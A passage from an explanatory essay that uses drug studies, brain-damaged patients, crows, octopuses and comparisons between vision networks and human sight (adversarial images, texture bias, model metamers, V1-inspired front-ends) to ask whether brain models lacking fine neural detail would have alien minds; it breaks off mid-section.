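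Brunton and colleagues suggest that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's, because all the learning took place in the interface. They compare this to reservoir computing, in which engineers feed a signal into a fixed, often random network and train only the part that reads the result. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that even 300 neurons produce activity varied enough for a trained program to turn into reasonable leg movements.

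eLife published the paper with reports from three reviewers, who welcomed the warning but found weaknesses in the experiment. The first reviewer wanted the team to run the obvious controls, by replacing the worm's network with a random one, shuffling its connections, or using a much simpler system. Without these controls, the suggestion that a random network would do as well is plausible but untested. The same reviewer pointed out that modellers often use reinforcement learning to stand in for the learning and tuning that a real animal goes through during development, so using it isn't always cheating.

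The other two reviewers questioned whether the worm's network was really irrelevant. Worm crawling and fly walking are both rhythmic, so the interface may have adapted a real rhythm in the worm's circuit to move legs. If so, the result might not extend to behaviour that isn't rhythmic. One reviewer suspected it would be harder to make a worm's connectome steer by sight or keep track of direction as a fly's internal compass does. This reviewer also asked how the team could have discovered that their model was meaningless if they hadn't known from the start that it contained a worm's connectome.

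Part of the answer is to run the tests that Shiu and colleagues ran. They shuffled the connections and found that the behaviour disappeared, and they predicted what would happen to real flies when particular neurons were silenced. The sphinx can't be used to predict the effects of silencing a fly's neurons, because a worm's neurons have no counterparts in a fly. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the sphinx simulates a walking fly but doesn't emulate one.

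The same difficulty would arise with a simulated human brain. Suppose a company builds a simplified model of a human brain and trains an interface until the whole system talks and acts like a person. If the interface is flexible enough, it could produce human behaviour from a brain model that works nothing like a brain, or from one that contributes almost nothing. The behaviour would not show that the system works as a human does, and it would be poor evidence about the system's motives or experience. The system might also stop behaving like a human in situations the training never covered.

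However, the sphinx doesn't show that such a system would have an alien mind, because the sphinx has little or no mind. Its inner workings differ from a fly's, but it matches the fly in the one behaviour that anyone tested. Different inner workings may therefore have no visible effect on behaviour, at least in simple cases. To learn more about a human-like system, researchers would have to disturb it and compare the results with what happens to people when injury, illness or drugs change their brains.

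## Altered human brains and the brains of other species

Drugs can change a brain's chemistry within an hour or two while leaving nearly all of its wiring intact. Surgery and disease can remove large parts of a brain while the remaining neurons keep their usual chemistry. Evolution has also arranged neurons much like ours into very different brains, such as those of crows and octopuses. All of these brains have fine neural detail, so none tests the claim directly. But they show roughly how much a mind changes when its chemistry changes more than its structure, or vice versa.

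### Dopamine drugs and compulsive gambling

Parkinson's disease kills neurons that make dopamine, and patients' movements become slow and stiff. Doctors treat it with drugs that replace the missing dopamine or with dopamine agonists, which activate dopamine receptors directly. According to *The role of dopamine in risk taking*, the first report of compulsive gambling in patients on dopamine treatment appeared in 2000. This was surprising because doctors had generally described people with Parkinson's as cautious, punctual and uninterested in novelty.

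Daniel Weintraub and his colleagues looked for compulsive gambling and three similar problems in 3,090 patients. As NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* explains, they picked patients at random from those attending specialist clinics in the United States and Canada, and interviewed them. A manufacturer supported the study. The medical news site MDedge reported these figures from the conference where the team presented its results:

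| Current problem | Patients taking a dopamine agonist | Patients not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| At least one of these | 17% | 7% |

At these rates, a thousand patients on an agonist would include about 35 compulsive gamblers, and a thousand patients not on one would include about 16. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the drug would be responsible for about 19 of the 35. But nobody assigned the drugs at random. Gambling problems are more likely in patients who developed Parkinson's young or have a history of drug or alcohol abuse, so if doctors prescribed agonists more often to those patients, the drug would be responsible for fewer than 19.

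*The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, found that people taking agonists reported most kinds of compulsive behaviour more often than people who had stopped taking them. Doctors had prescribed an agonist to both groups, so the difference is better evidence that the drug itself matters. It also suggests that the compulsion often fades after people stop taking the drug.

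Someone who becomes a compulsive gambler can still draw up a budget, plan a trip to a casino and hide the losses from their family. The main change is in how much they want to gamble. The claim about alien minds depends on this kind of asymmetry, in which desires change more than abilities. But 83% of the patients on agonists had none of the four problems, and the rest had problems that also occur in people without Parkinson's. About 1% to 2.5% of the general public, for example, gamble compulsively at some time in their lives.

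### Serotonin and moral judgement

Parkinson's patients have lost neurons as well as dopamine, so drug experiments on healthy people are easier to interpret. In one experiment, Molly Crockett and her colleagues gave volunteers a placebo, a comparison drug or citalopram, an antidepressant that slows the removal of serotonin from the gaps between neurons (summary posted on Bownds's blog, 2010). The volunteers then judged moral dilemmas, such as whether to kill one innocent person to save five. On citalopram they were more likely to say the harmful act was forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid.

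They also played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so rejecting an unfair offer punishes the person who made it. Volunteers on citalopram rejected fewer unfair offers, as we would expect if the drug made them more reluctant to hurt anyone. The effects were stronger in people who scored high on a measure of empathy.

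That last result suggests that the extra serotonin strengthened a reluctance people already had. If so, a simulated dose of citalopram would have little effect on a machine that had no aversion to harm. But a machine whose circuits did produce that aversion might keep it even if its builder had fixed serotonin at one ordinary level, though its moral judgements would vary less than ours.

A builder who wanted that variation would need more than one general setting for mood. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues had already found that most people are more averse to hurting others than to hurting themselves. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (2015), they found that serotonin and dopamine affect the value people place on harm in different ways.

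These changes are real but small. People who have taken no drugs also disagree about whether to kill one person to save five, and someone who switches from one common answer to another has not become alien to those who give the first.

### LSD with and without a receptor blocker

LSD changes experience much more than citalopram does. It acts on several types of serotonin and dopamine receptor, so researchers wanted to know which of them produces the effects. *Changes in global and thalamic brain connectivity in LSD-induced altered states* describes an experiment in which 24 healthy people each attended three sessions. They received only placebos in one session, a placebo and 100 micrograms of LSD in another, and the same dose of LSD with ketanserin, which blocks the serotonin 2A receptor, in the other. The order was random, and neither the volunteers nor the researchers knew which treatment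 was given in which session.

LSD alone altered the volunteers' experience and the way activity in different parts of the brain rose and fell together. Areas that handle the senses and movement became more closely linked with the rest of the brain, and areas that combine information became less so. With ketanserin, the changes in both experience and brain activity disappeared. Becker, Klaiber and colleagues (2022), in *Ketanserin Reverses the Acute Response to LSD*, confirmed ketanserin's effect in another randomised trial.

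A ten-thousandth of a gram of LSD, acting through one type of receptor, can transform what a person experiences for several hours while the brain's wiring stays almost the same. This is strong evidence that fine detail affects experience. A connectome would not show these receptors. But the pattern of LSD's effects across the brain matched the activity of the receptor's gene in each area of the cortex, so a fairly rough map of the receptors might be enough for a model.

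Ketanserin blocked many of the volunteers' 2A receptors. This prevented the LSD trip, but the volunteers did not report a strange new state of mind. A machine built without these receptors might therefore be like a person unaffected by LSD, which is hardly an alien mind. This evidence is only suggestive, because the block was temporary and perhaps incomplete, and the volunteers' brains had developed with working receptors.

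### Adults with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes treat severe childhood epilepsy by removing or disconnecting one hemisphere of the brain, an operation called a hemispherectomy. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults*, studied six people aged 20 to 31 who had this operation between the ages of three months and 11 years. Four had lost the right hemisphere and two the left.

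They scored between 91 and 118 on a test of verbal comprehension, with a mean of about 106, where the population average is 100. The two people without a left hemisphere, which usually handles most language processing, scored 101 and 109. All six did worse on a test of perceptual reasoning, with scores from 72 to 95 and a mean of 85. The operation also typically leaves people weak on one side of the body and blind to one half of what is in front of them.

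The team scanned the six while they rested and compared them with six matched volunteers and a larger sample of 1,482 people. Researchers group brain areas that tend to be active at the same time into networks for jobs such as vision or attention. Kliemann and colleagues found all seven of the networks they looked for in the single hemispheres, and the links within each network were about as strong as normal. The links between networks were unusually strong, and in four of the six people they were stronger than in 95% of the larger sample.

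The stronger links could be how one hemisphere makes up for the loss of the other. But in this small group, the people with the greatest cognitive difficulties seemed to have the strongest links, and those with more typical brain activity seemed to do better. If that holds up, these people recovered by regaining something like the usual human organisation in one hemisphere, rather than by finding an entirely different way to think.

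All six were unusually successful cases, and many people have worse outcomes. They were also children when they lost the hemisphere, and a young brain can reorganise itself more easily than an adult one. However, Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, found the same increase in links between networks in one adult. He was a high-functioning middle-aged man who had lost the use of most of one hemisphere after a massive stroke six years before the scans.

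*Intrinsic Functional Connectivity* is about cognition and brain activity, so it contains little about what these people want or feel. Still, they had grown up and learned to speak, and they could sit through tests and follow instructions. Kliemann said in Caltech's *Patients Missing One Brain Hemisphere Show Surprisingly Intact Neural Connections* that they have challenges, but that their abilities are remarkable for people missing half of their brain tissue. They are much better described as people with some impairments than as alien minds, even though they have lost far more of the brain than any drug alters.

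### A hemisphere cut off from the world

In a version of the operation called a hemispherotomy, surgeons leave the diseased hemisphere in the skull, with its blood supply, but cut its connections to the rest of the brain. The isolated hemisphere still has living human neurons, with all their ion channels, receptors and transmitters, and the internal connections they formed over the patient's life. But it receives almost no information from the senses and can't move the body.

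*Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* describes two patients whose isolated hemispheres still showed the usual networks. Blood flow in those hemispheres was just over a third of the normal rate in one patient and about three quarters in the other, and the researchers concluded that the isolated side had a lower level of consciousness. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, also found that the default-mode network stays active after the operation.

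An isolated hemisphere can't report what it experiences, so researchers have to infer its level of consciousness from brain measurements. Disease had also damaged these hemispheres before the surgery, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, these cases suggest that fine detail alone may not make a mind human, because a piece of brain can have all of the right chemistry and much of the right structure without, as far as anyone can tell, having an ordinary human mind.

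### The woman who panicked

Damage to a smaller area of the brain can remove a motive more selectively. The amygdala, a structure on each side of the brain, helps produce fear. In a patient known as SM, a rare genetic disorder called Urbach–Wiethe disease damaged the amygdala on both sides. According to Science Friday's *What Scared the Fearless Woman?*, spiders and other things that frighten most people did not frighten her.

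Then researchers asked SM to breathe gas containing 35% carbon dioxide, which makes the body's fluids more acidic and creates a feeling of suffocation. She panicked, and it was the first time anything had frightened her as an adult. Feinstein (2013), in *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage*, reported that the gas also caused fear and panic attacks in two other patients with similar damage. He concluded that people can feel fear without an amygdala, and that threats from outside and inside the body trigger fear in different ways.

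SM is a good example of a human mind with something missing. She had lost much of one motive, fear, but the fear she could still feel was one that anyone who has nearly drowned would recognise. Her case also fits the idea that basic drives depend on several parts of the brain, so removing one part doesn't always remove the whole drive.

Before the experiment, a psychologist could have tested SM with snakes, spiders and horror films and concluded that she was incapable of fear. As with the warmed crab circuits, it took unusual conditions to show otherwise. Testing whether a brain-like machine had human motives would therefore require conditions that its builders had not thought of, because a motive that seemed missing might still be there and one that seemed normal might be incomplete.

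### Psychopathy

People with psychopathy, like the capable sociopaths in Byrnes's argument, feel little guilt or concern for others. They are a more relevant example than SM in one respect, because the motives that are weak in them matter most to the people around them.

*What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?*, a review of earlier experiments, compares psychopathy with damage to the amygdala. When most people expect something unpleasant, such as an electric shock, they sweat slightly and startle more easily. Both responses are weaker in people with psychopathy. They are also slower to learn which signals come before something unpleasant and worse at recognising fear in other people's faces. People with amygdala damage have similar difficulties on comparable tests. According to the review, this is strong evidence that a poorly working amygdala causes the lack of fear in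 psychopathy.

This evidence is limited because the review compares separate studies of different groups, and two groups can do badly on the same test for different reasons. Most of the tests also measure fear rather than concern for others. SM's panic shows that even serious damage to the amygdala doesn't remove fear altogether. The comparison also doesn't establish whether psychopathy begins with receptors, wiring, upbringing or some mixture of these, so it can't show that leaving out fine detail would produce a similar mind.

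Even if leaving out fine neural detail produced a mind like that of a person with psychopathy, that mind might not be alien. A person with psychopathy still gets hungry, wants status, feels bored and speaks a language learned from other people. We can usually understand what such a person wants, even when we find it appalling.

### Crows and the missing cortex

In mammals, reasoning depends heavily on the neocortex, a sheet of tissue with six layers of neurons. Birds don't have one. In the early twentieth century, anatomists concluded from the apparently shapeless clusters of neurons in birds' brains that most bird behaviour must be reflex. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), this view began to change in the 1960s, when Harvey Karten found circuits in birds' brains that resembled those of the neocortex.

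Later experiments showed how wrong the anatomists had been. *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* describes a test in which eight crows had to reach food with pieces that were each too short. Four joined pieces together without being trained to, and one made tools from three or four pieces. Apart from humans, only a few captive great apes have done anything similar. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) gave crows problems that required using one tool to get another, with each stage hidden from the others. They concluded that the birds could keep the hidden stages in mind.

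In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, crows watched someone set up an apparatus and later chose a tool for it. Three of the four crows tested changed their choice to suit the apparatus they had seen. The sample was small, and five other crows had failed the initial training. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) compared ravens with apes and found similar abilities. The biologist Onur Güntürkün told Quanta Magazine that a bird with a 10-gram brain does much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one.

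Researchers have also recorded from single neurons while crows perform these kinds of mental work. They recorded in the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), a region at the back of the forebrain that does a similar job to the prefrontal cortex in mammals but has no layers. In *A neuronal correlate for time interval estimation in the crow’s telencephalon*, Johnston, Kirschhock and Nieder (2025) trained two crows to wait at least 1.5, 3 or 6 seconds before responding. Many NCL neurons responded most to one of these durations, and the researchers could use the activity of the whole group to predict how long a crow intended to wait. *Neuronal correlates of endogenous selective attention in the endbrain of crows* concludes from similar recordings that an animal can direct its attention without a layered cortex.

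### What a crow sees

In the best-known of these experiments, Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert trained two crows to report whether they had seen a shape on a screen (*A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird*, 2020). Some of the shapes were so faint that a crow would report the same one on some trials and miss it on others (University of Tübingen, *Tübingen researchers show conscious processes in birds’ brains for the first time*, 2020). Since the image was identical each time, any difference in the neurons' activity between those trials had to come from the crow.

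At first, neurons in the NCL mostly tracked how bright the shape was. A little later, their activity predicted whether the crow would report seeing something. The neurons weren't just preparing a movement, because the crow only learned afterwards, from a coloured signal, which movement would mean "yes".

The later activity could be the crow's judgement that there was a shape, stored until it was time to answer. Such a judgement might occur without any feeling, so the university overstated the result when it announced that the team had demonstrated subjective experience in birds. Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025), in *Conscious birds*, point out that supporters of different theories of consciousness would interpret the result differently. On one theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the NCL seems well connected enough to do this. On another, consciousness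 depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, and nobody has measured that in birds.

Maldarelli and Güntürkün think the evidence doesn't yet support a strong conclusion. Birds have cortex-like layers and columns in the areas that first handle sights and sounds, but the NCL, whose activity matched the crows' reports, has none. They suggest that the large-scale pattern of connections, with a few hubs linked to many specialised areas, may matter more than layers. If so, a builder who reproduced this pattern would have one of the more important things right.

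### The same circuits from different cells

Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago. Karten thought both had inherited their circuits from that ancestor. The anatomist Luis Puelles disagreed, because the circuits grow from different parts of the embryo in birds and mammals. Three studies published together in 2025 give the best evidence so far.

Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared chicks, mice and geckos in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*. All three have a circuit in which one group of neurons receives signals from the senses, a second combines them and a third sends the result elsewhere. The team injected chick embryos with a chemical that marks newly formed neurons to find out when each part of the circuit forms. The neurons that receive signals form first in the main bird circuit, but in mice other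 neurons form before them. The last neurons to form in the mouse cortex combine signals, while the last to form in the chick region they studied don't join the circuit.

The cells differ as well. Excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, had developed into different types in chicks and mice, judging by which genes were active. Inhibitory neurons had changed very little. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* reports the same contrast. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* examined the stretches of DNA that control genes and found that some excitatory neurons in birds still resemble those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. Birds and mammals therefore seem to have evolved similar circuits separately while keeping some of the same genetic tools. The experts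 Quanta Magazine interviewed still disagreed about whether Karten or Puelles was closer to the truth.

Bastienne Zaremba, who worked on one of the studies, said, "You can build the same circuits from different cell types." This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to leave out fine detail, because a cell's type depends partly on its internal chemistry, and two different sets of excitatory cells ended up supporting similar abilities. But evolution only replaced one kind of living cell with another, and the inhibitory neurons may have stayed the same because the circuits need them.

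Crows may be the closest thing in nature to the fourth outcome, an intelligent mind that differs from a human one rather than merely lacking parts of it. They solve some problems as apes do, but presumably don't want what apes want. We can't attribute this difference to their neurons, because crows also have wings, have different innate drives and grow up in nests.

### Octopuses on MDMA

Octopuses are much more distant relatives. They open jars, solve puzzles and escape from aquariums, though their brains have nothing like a cortex or the bird equivalent. They do have serotonin, and in 2018 Eric Edsinger and Gül Dölen tested whether it plays a part in their social behaviour by giving the octopuses MDMA (ecstasy), which releases serotonin and makes people more sociable.

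The test is hard to run on most octopuses, which avoid one another except to mate. *A Conserved Role for Serotonergic Neurotransmission in Mediating Social Behavior*, a commentary on the study, describes the main experiment. Each octopus started in the middle chamber of a three-chamber tank. One side chamber held an object and the other a male octopus, each inside a plastic container with holes. After a bath containing MDMA, the octopuses spent more time near the male than they had before.

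Only four octopuses took the drug in this experiment. Each had already been tested without it, so some of the change might have come from getting used to the tank or to the other animal. Dölen called the results preliminary in Neuroscience News' *Octopuses Given Ecstasy Reveal Genetic Link to Evolution of Social Behaviors* and said that other experiments would need to confirm them.

If they do, the same chemical affects sociability in two animals whose brains evolved almost entirely separately. That would support the view that the way chemistry shapes motives doesn't depend much on the brain's layout. An octopus on MDMA would be more sociable, but it would still have nothing close to a human mind, even though it has neurons, ion channels and serotonin. Builders who included every molecule but got the layout, the drives or the upbringing wrong could end up with a mind just as foreign to us.

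### From patients and animals to a machine

The drug studies support the claim in one important way, by showing that chemistry can change what people want or experience without an obvious loss of intelligence. A defender could argue that if altering one chemical does this much, leaving out all of them would do far more. By contrast, six people who lost half of their cortex seem to have remained recognisably human. Fine detail might therefore matter more to a mind's character than the brain's size or shape does.

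Larger chemical changes, however, usually impair people rather than making them stranger but equally capable. When a brain loses much of its dopamine, as in Parkinson's disease, the patient has trouble moving. Drugs that interfere more widely with ion channels and receptors cause confusion, seizures or, with anaesthetics, unconsciousness. These results look like an impaired mind or a system that doesn't work, with no sign of an alien intelligence.

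That comparison isn't quite fair to the claim either, because a drug disturbs a brain that developed with its usual chemistry. A machine could develop without that chemistry from the start, and might develop other ways to do what the chemicals do. Children who lost a hemisphere adapted in a somewhat similar way. Their brains recovered a familiar organisation, but they still had human neurons, and we don't know how a system without such neurons would end up organised.

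A builder would also be unlikely to set a neuromodulator's effect to zero. Like the chip with no sensor, a point neuron fitted to recordings from a calm brain would keep the neuromodulator's usual effect and miss only changes in that effect. The nearest human equivalent of a machine built from such neurons might be someone whose mood and alertness hardly ever varied, rather than someone with no serotonin.

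Like everyone else, the patients grew up among people, learned a human language and had human bodies. Most of their brain tissue was normal, except in the people with one hemisphere, who still had ordinary neurons in the remaining half and a working brainstem. Any of these could be the reason they stayed so recognisably human. A brain-like machine might have none of them, so we can't infer much about such a machine from people who remained human after losing an amygdala or a hemisphere.

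Unlike these people and animals, artificial neural networks have no neural chemistry, and some learn from enormous amounts of material people have produced. Researchers can give such networks the same tests as people and see whether the networks make the same mistakes.

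## Artificial vision networks compared with human sight

Vision is the area where engineers have most successfully left out the brain's detail. Networks that recognise objects in photographs borrow little from the visual cortex except its layered plan, and the best are now as accurate as people. If the missing detail made such a network see in an alien way, we would expect signs of this in its mistakes and in the parts of an image it relies on.

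### A borrowed plan

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of cats and found that signals pass through layers of neurons that respond to increasingly complex details, beginning with lines. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* explains, convolutional neural networks use a simplified version of this arrangement. Their early layers detect edges, and later layers combine the edges into larger patterns such as ears or faces.

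Each layer slides small filters across the image. Suppose a row of pixels has brightness 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, and the filter multiplies three neighbouring pixels by −1, 0 and 1 and adds the results. It gives 0 on the first three pixels, which are all the same, and 6 at the next two positions, where the jump in brightness marks an edge. The network learns the numbers in most of these filters by classifying many labelled photographs and adjusting its connections after each batch to reduce its errors.

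Unlike the visual cortex, a standard convolutional network has no spikes, neuromodulators or differently shaped cells. Its signals flow only forwards, while visual areas in the brain also send a great deal of information back. It also has no body or drives, and has usually learned from still photographs. Comparing it with people therefore does not isolate the effect of leaving out fine detail, because the network also lacks other components and a human's history of experience.

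Units in early artificial vision networks responded to pictures much as neurons do in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, an area that helps to recognise objects. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) tested hundreds of networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They found 111 that were about as accurate as people and four that were more accurate.

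### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that a network misidentifies it. The attacker searches for the alteration that most increases the network's error without changing any pixel by more than a small amount. People usually can't see the difference.

A simplified calculation shows how such small changes can matter. A colour picture 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose a network multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. An attacker raises every number with a positive weight by 1/255, one step of brightness in an ordinary image file, and lowers every number with a negative weight by the same amount. The total rises by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by only about 0.015.

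The usual defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the network while it is learning and teach it the correct label for each altered picture. This helps, but it takes a lot of computing power and makes the network less accurate on ordinary pictures. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025) still describes AI vision as highly vulnerable to these attacks.

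Adversarial images are good evidence that networks use some image features that people ignore. They are weaker evidence that human vision lacks such flaws, because the strongest attacks use the network's own connection strengths, and nobody can search a person's brain in the same way.

### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues reported another difference in an influential 2018 paper, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They had people and networks classify pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, chose it only 22.1% of the time.

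The team then trained the same type of network on photographs that a program had repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object. The network's preference for shape rose to 81%. The team had added nothing biological, so the original preference for texture must have come largely from the training pictures.

Later researchers doubted that the original test measured texture at all. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the "texture" in these pictures often included recognisable outlines and covered the background as well as the object. People also answered by clicking on icons showing each object's silhouette, which may have biased them towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also found that the supposed textures contained shapes.

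Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from pictures and measured how much of their accuracy people and neural networks kept. A basic ResNet-50 kept 80% when the researchers smoothed away the texture. When they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys small shapes, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. On the same shuffled pictures, a ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62%, and a newer convolutional network kept 65%. On this evidence, older networks depended too heavily on small shapes, and better training closed most of the gap with people.

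### Images that only a network recognises

Adversarial images show that a network can treat two pictures differently when people see them as the same. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for the opposite failure, in which a network treats two pictures as the same but people see them as completely different.

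Metamers are physically different things that produce the same response. For example, a screen can mix red and green light into a yellow that looks identical to pure yellow light, because both affect the eye's colour receptors in the same way. Networks have metamers too. If one stage of a network keeps only the average of two neighbouring pixels, a pair with brightness 2 and 8 is a metamer of a pair with brightness 5 and 5. Every later stage receives the same number for both pairs, so it cannot distinguish them.

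Feather and colleagues made metamers for real networks as follows:

1. They showed the network a photograph and recorded the activity A of all the units at one stage.
2. They gave it an image of random noise and recorded the activity A′ at the same stage.
3. They calculated the mismatch, ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, and changed the noise image slightly to reduce it, leaving the network itself alone.
4. They repeated this 24,000 times.
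5. They kept the result only if its activity matched the photograph's far better than two random photographs match each other, and if the network gave both the same label.

People then saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "truck". If a network ignores only what people ignore, people should recognise its metamers.

People recognised the metamers from the early stages, which look almost the same as the original photographs. The later the stage, the worse people did, and by the last stages they were close to guessing. Many of these images looked like static to them, although the network identified the bear or truck as clearly as it did in the original photograph. This happened with all ten standard networks in the first two experiments, including the two that ranked highest at the time for predicting activity in monkeys' brains. It also happened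 with networks that recognise spoken words, whose late-stage metamers sounded like noise.

The researchers then varied the training to find the cause. Networks that learned without labels, by grouping different views of the same picture, did no better at the final stages. Networks trained on the repainted photographs did no better either, so a preference for texture was not the cause. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, while training with random changes of the same size did not. Even after adversarial training, people found late-stage metamers much harder to recognise than natural images.

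People may also have strange metamers, but this method can't test for them because it requires access to all of a system's internal activity. Feather and colleagues reply that a system can recognise things without necessarily having this flaw, since changes to a network's training or design reduced it. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that human brains are free of the flaw.

Of all these tests, metamers come closest to showing an alien way of seeing. A network can confidently recognise a bear in an image that looks like static to people. A person with a damaged visual cortex may fail to recognise a bear, but doesn't make this mistake. The results also show that a network can agree with people about ordinary photographs and differ from them enormously on other images, much as the simplified neuron fitted ordinary recordings but failed when the chemistry changed.

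### Putting a visual cortex at the front

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), Dapello, Marques and colleagues compared 30 networks and found that those whose units best predicted the activity of neurons in a monkey's primary visual cortex (V1) were also the hardest to fool with adversarial images. So they replaced the first layers of several networks with a fixed model of V1 and trained the remaining layers as usual.

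The model has three parts. The first is a set of filters that each respond to stripes of a particular angle and width, in proportions that match recordings from monkeys. The second imitates V1's simple cells, which respond to stripes in an exact position, and its complex cells, whose responses depend less on position. The third adds random noise that grows with a unit's activity, as it does in real neurons. If a unit's average response is 4, the noise has a variance of 4, so the response typically varies by about 2 in either direction.

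The table gives the percentage of pictures each version of ResNet-50 identified correctly. The corrupted pictures had ordinary defects such as blur, fog or speckles.

| Network | Clean pictures | Corrupted pictures | Adversarial pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6 | 38.8 | 16.4 |
| With the V1 model | 71.7 | 40.0 | 51.1 |
| With adversarial training | 62.4 | 32.3 | 52.3 |

The V1 model tripled the network's accuracy on adversarial pictures, nearly matching adversarial training, and reduced its accuracy on clean pictures much less than that training did. It had little effect on accuracy with corrupted pictures.

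This is the most direct attempt to make a successful network more human-like by adding biology, but little of the biology it added counts as fine detail here. The model has no ion channels, transmitters or dendrites. A cell's preference for certain stripes depends largely on its connections, so only the model's noise clearly comes from detail finer than the wiring.

The noise mattered most. When Dapello and colleagues removed it, accuracy on adversarial pictures fell by 30.6 percentage points, which cancelled most of the gain, while accuracy on clean and corrupted pictures rose slightly. Adding the same noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 produced less than half of the total improvement, so the noise and the filters seem to work together. More than half of the gain remained when the team switched the noise off during the attack, so the noise does more than confuse the attacker. Training with it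 had apparently led the later layers to use more reliable features.

### Biology, noise or blurring

If a cruder method gives the same benefit, the network didn't need the biological detail. In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su and Kempe (2023) replaced the V1 filters with wavelets, a standard mathematical tool for breaking a signal into waves of different sizes, and the neural noise with noise of constant strength. They used small pictures from ten categories and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 8/255, at least eight times the limit Dapello and colleagues had set for attacks of this kind.

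Under one standard attack, the network with the V1 model was right 9.5% of the time, no better than guessing. With wavelets and a modest amount of constant noise, it was right 20.7% of the time and only slightly less accurate on clean pictures. An adversarially trained network scored 31.5%. Su and Kempe used a much smaller network than ResNet-50, so their figures don't contradict the earlier ones. But they do show that the V1 model protects mainly against weak attacks and that a method not based on monkey data can do better.

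Blurring may explain part of the benefit. Adversarial changes tend to consist of very fine patterns, so a network that relies on the coarse features of a picture is harder to fool. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, studied networks trained to represent pictures as a mouse's V1 does. On average, an attacker had to change the pixels more than twice as much to fool these networks as to fool ordinary ones. When the researchers combined the coarse features of one picture with the fine features of another, the mouse-trained network was more likely than an ordinary one to name the picture that had supplied the coarse features. Blurring pictures before giving them to an ordinary network also protected it. The preference for coarse features was weaker in networks trained on data from monkeys, whose eyesight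 is much sharper than a mouse's and closer to ours.

*Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) replaced the recordings from mice with similarities calculated directly from the pixels. Networks that learned from these similarities still resisted many attacks better than ordinary networks, though not every type.

However, blurring can't explain everything about the V1 model. When Dapello and colleagues removed its filters for fine stripes, which should have had an effect like blurring, the network did better on corrupted pictures but worse on adversarial ones. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) makes the strongest case that the biology matters. It compares two V1 models without noise, one with filters in the proportions found in monkeys and the other with filters spread evenly over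 the same range. The evenly spread version was about 9% less accurate on corrupted pictures, in relative terms, and did worse on all 15 types of corruption. Both had similar numbers of filters for fine patterns, so the researchers reject blurring as the explanation. In Dapello and colleagues' original study, though, the same change lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point on corrupted pictures and not at all on adversarial ones.

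Feather and colleagues compared the V1 model with a purely technical fix. Many networks shrink a picture without smoothing it first, which creates false patterns, like the shimmer of a striped shirt on television. A network that smoothed first was as hard to fool as one with the V1 model, and people recognised its metamers much more easily. Here the simpler change brought the network closer to human vision than imitating the brain did.

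Together, the later studies attribute some of the benefit to the biology, mostly to its mix of filters. A good deal of the benefit comes from noise and a preference for coarse features, which engineers can supply without copying neurons. This counts against Cao's and Chirimuuta's expectation that substitutes for the brain's biology will require enormous resources, at least for this part of vision. It doesn't show what adding realistic dendrites or neuromodulators would do. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) extends the model to the stages of vision before the cortex, but not to the chemistry inside cells.

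### Whether better networks become more brain-like

For years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also made more human-like errors and predicted brain activity better. Linsley and colleagues argue that this trend has now gone into reverse. They used three measures:
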